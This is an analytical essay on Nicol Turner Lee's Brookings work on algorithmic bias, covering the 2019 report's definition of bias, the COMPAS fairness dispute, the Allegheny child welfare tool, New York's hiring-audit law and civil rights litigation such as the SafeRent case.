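# Nicol Turner Lee's Brookings work on algorithmic bias and the AI Equity Lab

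## How the 2019 report defines and detects algorithmic bias

Nicol Turner Lee is a sociologist who studies how technology affects social justice. She is a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and directs its Center for Technology Innovation. She also launched the AI Equity Lab in 2023, according to her Brookings staff profile. In 2019, as a fellow at the Center, she co-wrote *Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation*, a long Brookings report on discrimination by computers. Her co-authors were Paul Resnick, a professor of information at the University of Michigan, and Genie Barton, who headed the Institute for Marketplace Trust at the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organization.

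The report covers algorithms that draw inferences about people and so help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or bail. It calls the companies and agencies that build or use these algorithms "operators". The authors proposed tools, including a "bias impact statement" and regular audits, to help operators find bias before it does damage.

The report draws on existing research and two roundtables. Its appendix lists 40 participants, including the three authors and three other Brookings staff. Facebook sent four people, and Google and Microsoft sent two each. Civil society groups such as Upturn and the Center for Democracy and Technology also took part, as did academics including Jon Kleinberg and Sharad Goel, whose papers come up below. The recommendations are the authors' own, not a consensus of the participants. The report discloses that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft give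 money to Brookings and that Resnick consulted for Facebook. It still uses four of those five companies as examples of bias or of systems that needed fixing.

### The definition

Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton count an outcome as biased if it is systematically less favorable to members of some group and there is "no relevant difference between groups that justifies such harms."

Anyone with the data can check the first condition, that a group does worse, by counting. The second requires a moral judgment about which differences are "relevant" and whether one "justifies" the worse outcome. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) uses, for a different purpose, the example of a car insurer that charges men more than women because men have more accidents. Men as a group do worse, so the first condition holds. Whether the accident figures justify the higher price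 depends on whether a careful man should pay for other men's crashes, which is a moral question that we can't settle with data. Solon Barocas of Cornell raised the same difficulty at a roundtable when he asked whether a very accurate model that still produces unequal outcomes is unfair or only unfortunate.

The report's definition is meant to cover two concepts from US law. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because they belong to a group the law protects from discrimination, such as one defined by race or sex. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that appears neutral, whether or not anyone intended the harm. According to a footnote, lawmakers did not have AI in mind when they framed these terms, and an algorithm can learn to treat similar groups differently without being instructed to. The definition is also broader than the law. It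 could apply to a college whose software rejects rural or low-income applicants, though neither group has federal protection.

### Where bias comes from

The report stresses two causes, historical human bias and unrepresentative data.

The report's main example of historical bias is a recruiting tool at Amazon. Engineers trained the tool on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from white men, and judged "fit" against a mostly male engineering department. The tool learned word patterns instead of identifying skills. It marked down any résumé containing the word "women's" and downgraded women who had attended women's colleges. Amazon removed the offending terms but could not be sure that the tool would not find another way to rank men higher, so it dropped the project. The report puts this last detail in a footnote, but it probably deserves more prominence because it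 shows that removing explicit terms does little when the rest of the data contains the same pattern.

Algorithms can also reinforce past prejudice. A Black consumer who mostly sees ads for high-interest credit cards may click on one, and the system then shows more of them. Because it never shows ads for cheaper cards, it never collects evidence that the same person would have preferred one.

For unrepresentative data the report turns to the MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. They used portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist made the final call on each person's skin type. The programs made these shares of errors:

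| Program | All faces | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% |

The Brookings report gives the figures in the last column correctly, but it says the three products had error rates of less than one percent "overall", which is the figure for lighter-skinned men. The actual overall rates run from 6% to 12%. The mistake doesn't remove the inequality, but it makes the products look much better on average than they were. The report also says that most training sets for facial recognition are estimated to be more than 75% male and more than 80% white, but the matching figures in *Gender Shades* (77.5% and 83.5%) describe a single benchmark of celebrity photographs.

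The case also has a problem as an illustration of cause. The report attributes the errors largely to the scarcity of darker faces in the training data, but none of the three vendors had disclosed its training data, so outsiders could not check. Buolamwini and Gebru partly ruled out image quality as an explanation, because the South African portraits were of even quality and showed much the same pattern. On training data, they only suggested that darker skin may be associated with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the data. That explanation is plausible, but the study measured the gap in errors without establishing its cause.

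### Why hiding race or sex may not help

Withholding race and sex from an algorithm often fails to prevent bias because other data can act as proxies for them. A zip code can stand in for race, and height for sex. When Amazon chose areas for same-day delivery, it looked at whether a zip code had enough Prime members, was near a warehouse and had enough people willing to deliver there. Race was not one of the criteria, but the choice still left out poor, mostly Black neighborhoods.

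Turner Lee and her co-authors call that result discriminatory even if nobody intended it. By their own definition, they would need to show that distance and customer numbers do not justify the difference, but they do not. Some such argument is hard to avoid because, as Corbett-Davies and Goel note, nearly every variable in common predictive models correlates at least partly with a protected trait, and some strongly correlated ones, such as education in hiring, may be legitimate.

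Blinding an algorithm to a trait such as sex can also add bias. COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on the risk that they will offend again, and some courts consult it when they decide whom to release before trial. In many places women reoffend less often than men with similar records. In Broward County, Florida, where the score ignored sex, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, against more than 60% of men with the same score. A woman with a seven was about as risky as a man with a five. A judge who treated the same score as the same risk for both sexes would jail some women while releasing men who were more dangerous. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

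According to Brookings' account of the report's launch, detecting bias often requires data on traits that an operator might prefer not to collect. Privacy law can also hinder collection, so the report recommends legal protection for operators who gather such data to test for bias. The people affected by an algorithm's decisions are even less able to detect bias, because a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. Disparate impact usually shows up only in data on a large pool of people, according to Brookings' *Highlights* of a later panel that Turner Lee moderated.

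### The dispute over COMPAS

The report suggests comparing outcomes between groups, if possible in a simulation before the system is deployed. If men score higher than women on a job-matching tool, that is a reason to investigate but not proof of bias, since some unequal outcomes are fair. An operator might instead check whether the algorithm makes more mistakes about one group, though the COMPAS case shows why that comparison isn't conclusive either.

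In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County and described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters matched scores from 2013 and 2014 to later criminal records. They counted a score of five or more as higher risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The rows below show the results for Black and white defendants among the 7,214 people they could follow for two years. The first row comes from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which reanalyzed the same data.

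| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended (the base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a flag (the false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who did reoffend, share without a flag (the false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a flag, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica looked at the two middle rows and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe looked at the last row, which shows that flagged defendants in both groups reoffended at nearly the same rate. It held that this condition, known as predictive parity, was the right test. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company, later renamed Equivant, objects that the reporters' statistics ignored the groups' different base rates. Reoffending rates were also similar among defendants with the same score. In *Algorithmic decision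 making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found that 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants with a score of seven went on to reoffend. A chapter on the case in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right and were measuring different things.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica made a mistake in assembling its two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake changes the share of flags that prove correct but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

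The Brookings report summarizes Northpointe's position fairly, but its account of ProPublica's is less precise. It says that Black defendants were more likely to get a higher score than whites who were "equally likely to re-offend", and that this led to longer detention before trial. ProPublica compared people who had the same eventual outcome, not the same likelihood of re-offending at the start. On likelihood, as far as anyone can estimate it from the scores, the two groups came out about even. ProPublica's analysis also measured scores and new arrests, not time in jail.

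### Why the measures conflict

The conflict follows from arithmetic, as a hypothetical example shows. Two groups each have 1,000 defendants, of whom 500 in group A and 200 in group B will reoffend. For both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of its flags are correct.

- In group A it flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders. If those 300 are 60% of all flags, there are 500 flags, and 200 of them are wrong. They fall on the 500 people who would not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40%.
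- In group B it flags 120 of the 200 reoffenders. That makes 200 flags in all, 80 of them wrong, spread over 800 people who would not reoffend. The false positive rate is 10%.

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a flag as a harmless person in group B, although nobody built the tool to treat the groups differently. One could force group A's rate down to 10%, which allows 50 wrong flags. To keep 60% of flags correct, the tool could then flag only 75 of the 500 reoffenders and would miss the other 425. Something always gives. Chouldechova puts the relation in one equation, where *p* is the base rate, PPV the share of flags that are correct, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates:

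FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but a different *p*, their false positive rates have to differ.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved more generally that when scores express a probability, no method can meet three conditions at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The first condition, calibration, is that scores should match actual rates in each group. For example, about 30% of people with a score of 30% should reoffend. The second is that people who will reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who won't reoffend should too.

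If reoffenders in a group have an average score of *x* and everyone else in it averages *y*, calibration implies that the group's overall average equals its base rate *p*. So px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too, unless x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

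### Who should choose

Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton cite this theorem and conclude that fairness is "a human, not a mathematical, determination" based on shared ethical beliefs. They add that serious decisions about people therefore need human involvement, and that COMPAS cannot replace a judge's discretion.

The first half of this seems right. Chouldechova likewise calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. But the theorem shows only that somebody has to choose between measures, not who. A legislature, a court, the county that buys the tool or the people it scores could each claim that role. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer a judge to an algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that their result applies to human decision-makers too, so a judge who overrules the score case by case will also end up with some kind of unequal error rates. ProPublica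 and Northpointe plainly did not share the same beliefs. The report says that someone should establish principles for which error rates to equalize in which situations, but it offers none.

Some researchers think the choice is less open than this suggests. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and Corbett-Davies and Goel see the impossibility theorems as a conflict between criteria that were poor to begin with. They reason that if more people in one group really are high-risk, an accurate tool with a single cutoff will flag more of that group, including more who do not reoffend. They prefer to treat people of similar risk alike.

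Northpointe's test also has a weakness. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to free every white defendant. In both groups 20% reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. The official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the arrest records of white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cutoff is the same for everyone, but the official detains the Black defendants scored at 40% and no white defendants.

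COMPAS and its critics both count arrests, and police may arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same conduct, especially for minor offenses such as drug use. Part of the gap between 51% and 39% could therefore reflect policing rather than crime. The difference in arrest records is real, but whether it is a *relevant* difference under the second condition of the report's definition depends on how it came about.

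### Fairness against accuracy

The report treats a possible loss of accuracy as a separate problem and relies on the Broward County study by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who compared rules that each detain 30% of defendants. The rule that prevented the most violent crime detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Violent crime by released defendants rose by an estimated 7% under a rule that equalized false positive rates between the two groups, and 14% of the people that rule detained were low-risk defendants whom the first rule would have released. Violent crime rose by 9% under a rule that equalized detention rates.

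The constraints in that study are formal criteria from computer science, though the report describes them as legal and societal definitions of fairness. The paper also points out that the crime-minimizing rule meets an idea of equality, since it holds everyone to the same standard. The apparent conflict between fairness and safety is therefore partly a conflict between two notions of fairness.

The 2019 report recommends looking first for ways to narrow disparities without hurting a model's performance. A handful of roundtable participants thought that fairness and performance could often improve together, for instance when developers fix bugs or add data on groups missing from the training set.

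Recent evidence from property taxes supports them, at least in that field. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied 26 million home sales across 95% of US counties. Assessors tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too much tax. When the researchers gave a simple valuation model more facts about each property, accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. In a second test, adding public census data to the assessments that counties actually use made a significant difference in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both measures improved in 229 of those.

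These results do not overturn the ones from Broward County. In the tax study, fairness means that assessed values track sale prices across cheap and expensive homes. A perfectly accurate assessment is therefore also perfectly fair, and the theorem about base rates does not apply. Smith and colleagues also caution that most assessors start from crude models that could be much improved, and that trade-offs may be more common where an agency is already close to the best it can do.

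## The remedies the report proposed and how they have fared

The main remedy in the 2019 report is the bias impact statement, a set of questions that an operator answers about its own algorithm. Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton also recommended regular audits, more diverse design teams, two kinds of regulatory relief and better public understanding of algorithms.

### The bias impact statement

An operator first checks its idea against nondiscrimination law. It then works through the questions while designing the algorithm, ideally with people from several departments, and uses them again as a guide when it launches and monitors the system. The template in the Brookings report has five groups of questions:

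- What will the algorithm decide, whom will it affect most, is the training data diverse and reliable, and which groups might it harm?
- How and when will the operator test for bias, and what threshold will it use for measuring and correcting it?
- What does the operator gain, what could go wrong, what will it do then, and how open will it be about the design?
- How will developers and customers give feedback, and is there a role for civil society groups?
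- Is the design team representative enough to foresee how the algorithm will work in different cultures, and which laws apply?

The question about openness refers to "internal partners, clients, and customers". For hiring software, the customer is the employer, so a vendor could answer it fully without telling job applicants anything. The operator doesn't have to publish its answers either.

The authors compare their template with the algorithmic impact assessment, which the AI Now Institute at New York University had earlier proposed for public agencies in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018). Before acquiring a system, an agency would publish a description of it, an assessment of its likely harms and a plan for giving outside researchers access. The public could then comment. People who found the assessment inadequate could go to an oversight body or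 a court, which could keep the agency from using the system. The agency would renew the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.

The Brookings authors suggest that AI Now's process may lack forethought, and describe it as notifying people once bias appears to have occurred. That order is wrong, because AI Now wanted agencies to notify the public before committing to a system. Both proposals start with operators assessing themselves, but only AI Now's gives outsiders a way to contest the result. Reisman and colleagues warned that without oversight, an assessment could become a box that agencies tick and forget. Canada has since required its agencies to complete a checklist-style version, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*.

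### Trying the questions on a résumé screener

A study of hiring software illustrates what the questions can catch. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, a Brookings article (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), describes a simulation with 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. The researchers put different names on the same résumés, using 20 first names for each of four groups (Black women, Black men, white women and white men), all with the surname Williams. Three language models turned each résumé and job description into a list of numbers, and the researchers measured how similar the lists were. They then took the 10% of résumés closest to each job description and checked whether one group appeared significantly more often than another.

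Each comparison had 27 tests, one for each pairing of the three models with the nine occupations. The table combines the article's results with those in the full paper, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), which reports more comparisons.

| Names compared | Tests favoring the first group | Tests favoring the second group | No significant difference |
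|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men and women | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and white women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |

These percentages are shares of tests, not of résumés. The paper shows only that white men did significantly better than Black men in every test. The article says that Black men's résumés were selected 0% of the time compared with white men's, which makes it sound as if no Black man's résumé was selected.

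Only the name changed, so no difference in qualifications could justify the gaps. The result therefore fits the 2019 report's definition of bias unusually well. Would the bias impact statement have caught this bias?

Asking whether the training data was diverse would not have helped an employer much, because the three models build on Mistral-7B, whose training data is secret. Asking which groups to worry about works only if the employer thinks of combinations, such as race and sex together. An employer that checked sex alone would see a moderate preference for men and could miss that Black men did worst.

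The question about testing is the most likely to expose the problem, because swapping names on résumés is easy. But the answer depends heavily on how the employer picks the names, and the wrong list could give a falsely reassuring result. Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the US population. When they used equally common names, the models favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The Brookings article leaves this out. The finding suggests that the models may be reacting partly to how familiar a name is, though the first result still matters because real applicants' names do differ in how common they are.

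Even with a good test, the operator has to set the threshold, so two employers could both complete the statement and respond differently to the same result. Suppose a screener passes 1,000 of 10,000 white applicants and 850 of 10,000 equally qualified Black applicants. An employer that looks for statistically significant differences would act, because a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. An employer that follows the common rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's would do nothing, because here it is 85%.

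The template also includes a question about how the operator will respond to a bad outcome. Deleting names may not be enough to fix one, because colleges, addresses and word choice can also reveal race or sex, as Amazon found with its recruiting tool.

### Audits in Allegheny County

The report's model of outside review is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The county around Pittsburgh has used it since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The tool draws on records from child welfare, the courts, the jail and other county systems, but does not use race. It gives each report a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a court will remove a child from the home within two years. Staff investigate the highest-scoring reports by default, and a supervisor must approve any exception.

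Turner Lee and her co-authors praised Allegheny County for inviting independent evaluation of its Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Their report says findings in 2017 showed that white children with the highest scores were less likely to be removed from home than Black children with similar scores. Either the tool overstated the risk to white children or officials removed Black children more readily at the same risk, and the figures alone aren't enough to determine which. The county took the findings into account when it rebuilt the tool in 2018. Its web page on the tool also lists an ethical review, an evaluation of how staff used the tool and a study of its effects by a Stanford researcher.

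Six years later, Turner Lee presented the same child welfare tool to Congress as an example of harm. In *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2025), she said it had disproportionately flagged Black families for mandatory neglect investigations and that social workers had disagreed with its risk ratings a third of the time. She named Allegheny only in a footnote citing an April 2022 Associated Press story, and did not mention the county's outside reviews in that passage.

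She was right about the flags. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, found that the tool put 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children in its "mandatory" category. The AP story, in the version carried by the Pulitzer Center, also reported that the tool on its own would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of all others. But the tool never acted on its own. Stapleton and colleagues compared that hypothetical with what staff actually did:

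| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Staff who overruled the tool kept the gap from growing, so their frequent disagreement can count as a safeguard as well as a sign of a bad tool. The study also shows how much an audit can depend on the accuracy of its data. These figures come from a second analysis, which the researchers ran after the county sent them corrected data. The tool alone was more accurate than staff using it in the first analysis (51.0% against 46.5%) but slightly less accurate in the second (48.4% against 50.4%). The main finding about race held in both.

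The most detailed evaluation so far, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), favors the county. It covers 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Afterwards, that gap shrank by about 3.3 points, mostly among the highest-risk reports. The gap in removals from home shrank by about 1.7 points, or 48%. For removals, the researchers could also compare neglect reports with abuse reports, which state law sends to an investigator whatever the tool predicts, and they found a similar result.

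Two of the three authors disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county. The authors also found that the gap probably narrowed partly because the tool added high-risk white families to the pool, which does not spare Black families an investigation. On the other hand, staff screened out fewer children who then had to be removed within six months. This error fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* gives larger reductions, such as an 83% drop in the investigation gap, but that figure covers only the highest-risk reports.

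*Better Together* (2025), a field experiment with a child-protection algorithm, provides similar evidence. Staff with access to the algorithm showed smaller racial gaps in their decisions about low-risk children, though the estimates are imprecise.

The tool flags Black families more often, but the evidence suggests that it modestly reduced the racial gap left by human judgment. Turner Lee's testimony mentions only the higher rate of flags. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the flags are fair, because the tool learns from past removals, which may themselves reflect bias. The ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* argues, from an analysis with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that the tool could produce racial gaps in investigations. WESA (2023), a Pittsburgh radio station, carried an AP report that Justice Department lawyers had urged people to file complaints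 about possible bias against people with disabilities, an issue that a study of racial gaps can't settle.

Allegheny's experience does support the report's case for outside review in one respect. People can debate the tool in this much detail because the county gave data to its critics as well as its partners.

### When audits became compulsory

Private employers have less reason to be so open, but New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits since 2023. An employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor check it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

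The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the highest group's share. If a tool selects 20% of white men and 12% of Black men, the "impact ratio" for Black men is 0.6. The city's rules require ratios for combinations of race and sex, so an audit could catch the pattern that Wilson and Caliskan found. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a stricter standard that would require a documented justification for any ratio below 0.8 and an estimate of uncertainty for every ratio.

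*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has no such tool. In their Brookings article, Wilson and Caliskan criticize the exemption for tools that leave more to human judgment, pointing out that people tend to trust a computer's recommendation, so adding a human may entrench discrimination instead of correcting it.

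Enforcement has also been weak. In a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, auditors found at least 17 potential cases of noncompliance among 32 companies, while the city's consumer protection department had found only one among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but most test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. Rejected applicants are also unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer used.

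New York's experience shows that a legal duty achieves little when the operator decides whether it applies. Too few audits took place in public to show that audits fail to find bias.

### Diverse design teams

The 2019 report also recommends that operators hire more diverse teams, an idea Turner Lee had developed in *Detecting racial bias in algorithms and machine learning* (2018). That paper discusses the photo app FaceApp, which lightened Black users' skin, and a Google program that labeled two Black people as "gorillas." She argued that developers tend to overlook what is outside their own cultural experience and that a more diverse team could have prevented the Google error. At the time, Black and Hispanic workers together made up less than 6% of US programmers, software developers and similar staff.

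The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare diverse teams with others. FaceApp's developer blamed the training data, which a different team might have used too. Turner Lee called the arguments about how bias arises "unsettled".

For *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers write programs to predict people's math scores and randomly varied the quality of the training data. Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. The researchers found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging across groups improved the predictions.

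This is evidence against the simple claim that a programmer's identity makes their code fairer, but it gives some support to mixed teams. A diverse team might help most at an earlier stage, when it decides what to build and whom to test it on. The experiment couldn't measure that because all the participants had the same task. There are good reasons to open technical jobs to more people in any case, but an operator shouldn't treat a diverse team as a substitute for better data and testing.

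### Sandboxes and safe harbors

The report asks Congress for two kinds of relief from regulation. One is a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test a product under lighter rules for a limited time while officials watch. The report cites financial technology, where some countries already let firms try new services this way. It adds that sandboxes need active oversight until the technology and the rules mature.

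A safe harbor is a rule that a specified practice will not count as a violation. The report's most useful example would protect operators who collect sensitive data, such as applicants' race, solely to find and correct bias.

The report also suggests a much broader version, modeled on Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what users post. It could exempt operators from liability in some contexts and keep protections where harms are "easier to identify". This seems backwards for algorithmic bias, because a rejected applicant can't see or prove the harms that are hard to identify. An exemption for those harms would remove pressure on operators where outsiders can apply the least.

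The EU chose something closer to the narrow version. Article 10 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them. The provision removes an obstacle to testing without excusing providers whose systems discriminate.

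The authors also want the public to learn how algorithms use their data, so that people can spot bias and report it. This may help with visible errors, such as a program that misidentifies a face, but it helps much less with loan or job applications, where people see only their own result.

### The case for leaving it to operators

The main objection to these remedies is that most of them are voluntary. The operator decides whether to write a bias impact statement, picks the test and the threshold, judges the result and can keep it all private. A company that profits from a biased tool has a reason to set a lenient threshold.

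Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton rely on operators anyway, partly because a flexible template can fit very different algorithms and because operators can act during design, before a regulator or court would hear of a problem. They expect operators to want to act, since biased products bring lawsuits and embarrassment while fairer ones earn trust, and they suggest public recognition for good practice. They also worry that rules written in anticipation of harm could hold back useful technology. They do, however, ask Congress to update civil rights law for the digital world.

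The argument about timing is the strongest, since no outside body can review every design decision. The argument about incentives is weaker, because operators face lawsuits and embarrassment only when somebody discovers the bias, and the report's remedies leave much of that discovery to the operators themselves.

The report states that the general support Brookings receives from Facebook, Google and three other technology companies did not influence its findings, and that Resnick's views are his own despite his consulting for Facebook. Self-regulation suits these companies, and the section on audits presents Facebook's review of its own civil rights record as a good example. None of this shows that money shaped the advice, and the proposal to update civil rights law could expose these companies to more claims.

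## Turner Lee's case for governing AI through civil rights law

In their 2019 Brookings report, Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton propose, ahead of the bias impact statement, that Congress clarify how older civil rights laws apply online. They name the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers hiring, promotion and firing; the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers the sale, rental and financing of homes; and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which covers lending. Most such laws predate the internet, and the authors expected that clearer rules would make developers more careful about what they build.

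Turner Lee (2019), in *Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*, presented the proposal to a House task force on AI in finance that June. The report had said that Congress "can" clarify the laws, but she testified that it "must modernize" them. She did not say which words of which statute should change. She also asked for sandboxes, safe harbors and a "gold seal of approval" for companies that follow good practice.

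Her argument, as it has developed since, runs roughly like this:

- US law already forbids discrimination in decisions about housing, credit and jobs.
- A company that hands such a decision to an algorithm keeps that duty.
- An algorithm can discriminate without anyone intending it.
- The law therefore has to cover effects as well as intent.
- Somebody must have the information, money and legal power to enforce it.

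Few dispute that the statutes cover these decisions, but people disagree about effects, enforcement and how far the duty extends to companies that only supply the software.

### Discrimination without intent

Disparate impact, the legal doctrine about a rule's effects, comes from the 1971 Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma or passing test scores for its better jobs. About 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Employees who had never met the requirements were doing the same jobs well. The Court ruled unanimously for the Black workers who sued. Its opinion, reprinted by Teaching American History, makes "business necessity" the test for a rule that shuts out one group more than another.

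Congress wrote the doctrine into the employment part of the 1964 Act in 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?*. The burden of proof moves back and forth between the two sides:

1. The worker identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes disproportionate harm to a protected group.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
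3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that would serve the same purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Housing law works similarly. The National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Disparate Impact* explains that the federal housing department adopted a three-step standard for disparate impact claims in 2013. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted these claims under the Fair Housing Act but set limits on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disparate Impact Claims Under the Fair Housing Act*. The main limit is that the person suing must connect a statistical gap to something the defendant does.

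These steps closely match the two conditions in the 2019 definition of algorithmic bias. The law adds a court to decide whether a worse outcome is justified and a rule about who has to prove what. It doesn't specify which error rates to compare, so a dispute like the one over COMPAS could continue in court.

Some of the evidence in Turner Lee's 2019 testimony would not satisfy the first step. She told the task force that in 2017 lenders turned down 19.3% of Black applicants for home loans and 7.9% of white applicants. These figures don't identify a practice that causes the gap, and differences in income or debt could explain part of it. She also made stronger claims in person than in writing. FCW (2019), a magazine about government technology, quoted her as telling the members that "we are seeing people being denied credit" because of their browsing histories and social media profiles, whereas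 her written testimony mostly describes what such data can or could do. The magazine also mentions a Berkeley study which found that automated lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers more for mortgages, but in some cases discriminated less than human lenders.

### The SafeRent case

A lawsuit over tenant screening in Massachusetts tested whether the doctrine works when outsiders cannot inspect the algorithm. Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black women with federal housing vouchers, sued SafeRent Solutions in 2022. Judge Angel Kelley's *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023) set out the facts as the women alleged them.

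SafeRent turns an applicant's credit history, bankruptcies, late payments and evictions into a score between 200 and 800. Each landlord picks a minimum score but doesn't know how SafeRent weighs these factors and cannot change the formula. The score ignored vouchers, although Louis's voucher paid about 69% of her rent. When a management company rejected her because of her score, she offered references from landlords and employers. The company replied that it could not override the result. She ended up in a more expensive apartment in an area with more crime.

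SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because landlords make the decisions. Kelley disagreed. The Act forbids making housing unavailable because of race, and it doesn't limit liability to whoever makes the final decision. If landlords could neither alter the formula nor see inside it, SafeRent could plausibly be the one making the decisions. The Justice Department had supported the women in a court filing, and the housing department's top lawyer said screening policies get no exemption "just because decisions are made by algorithm."

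The company also objected that the women had no figures on whom its score had excluded. The women relied instead on national credit scores, which in October 2021 had a median of 725 for white consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 612 for Black consumers. Kelley accepted this as enough to begin with. If poor credit lowers the SafeRent score, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often have poor credit, they will predictably be rejected more often. She did not require the women to give the exact weights, because SafeRent kept them secret. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in 1971, when it used statewide figures on schooling instead of figures on Duke Power's own applicants.

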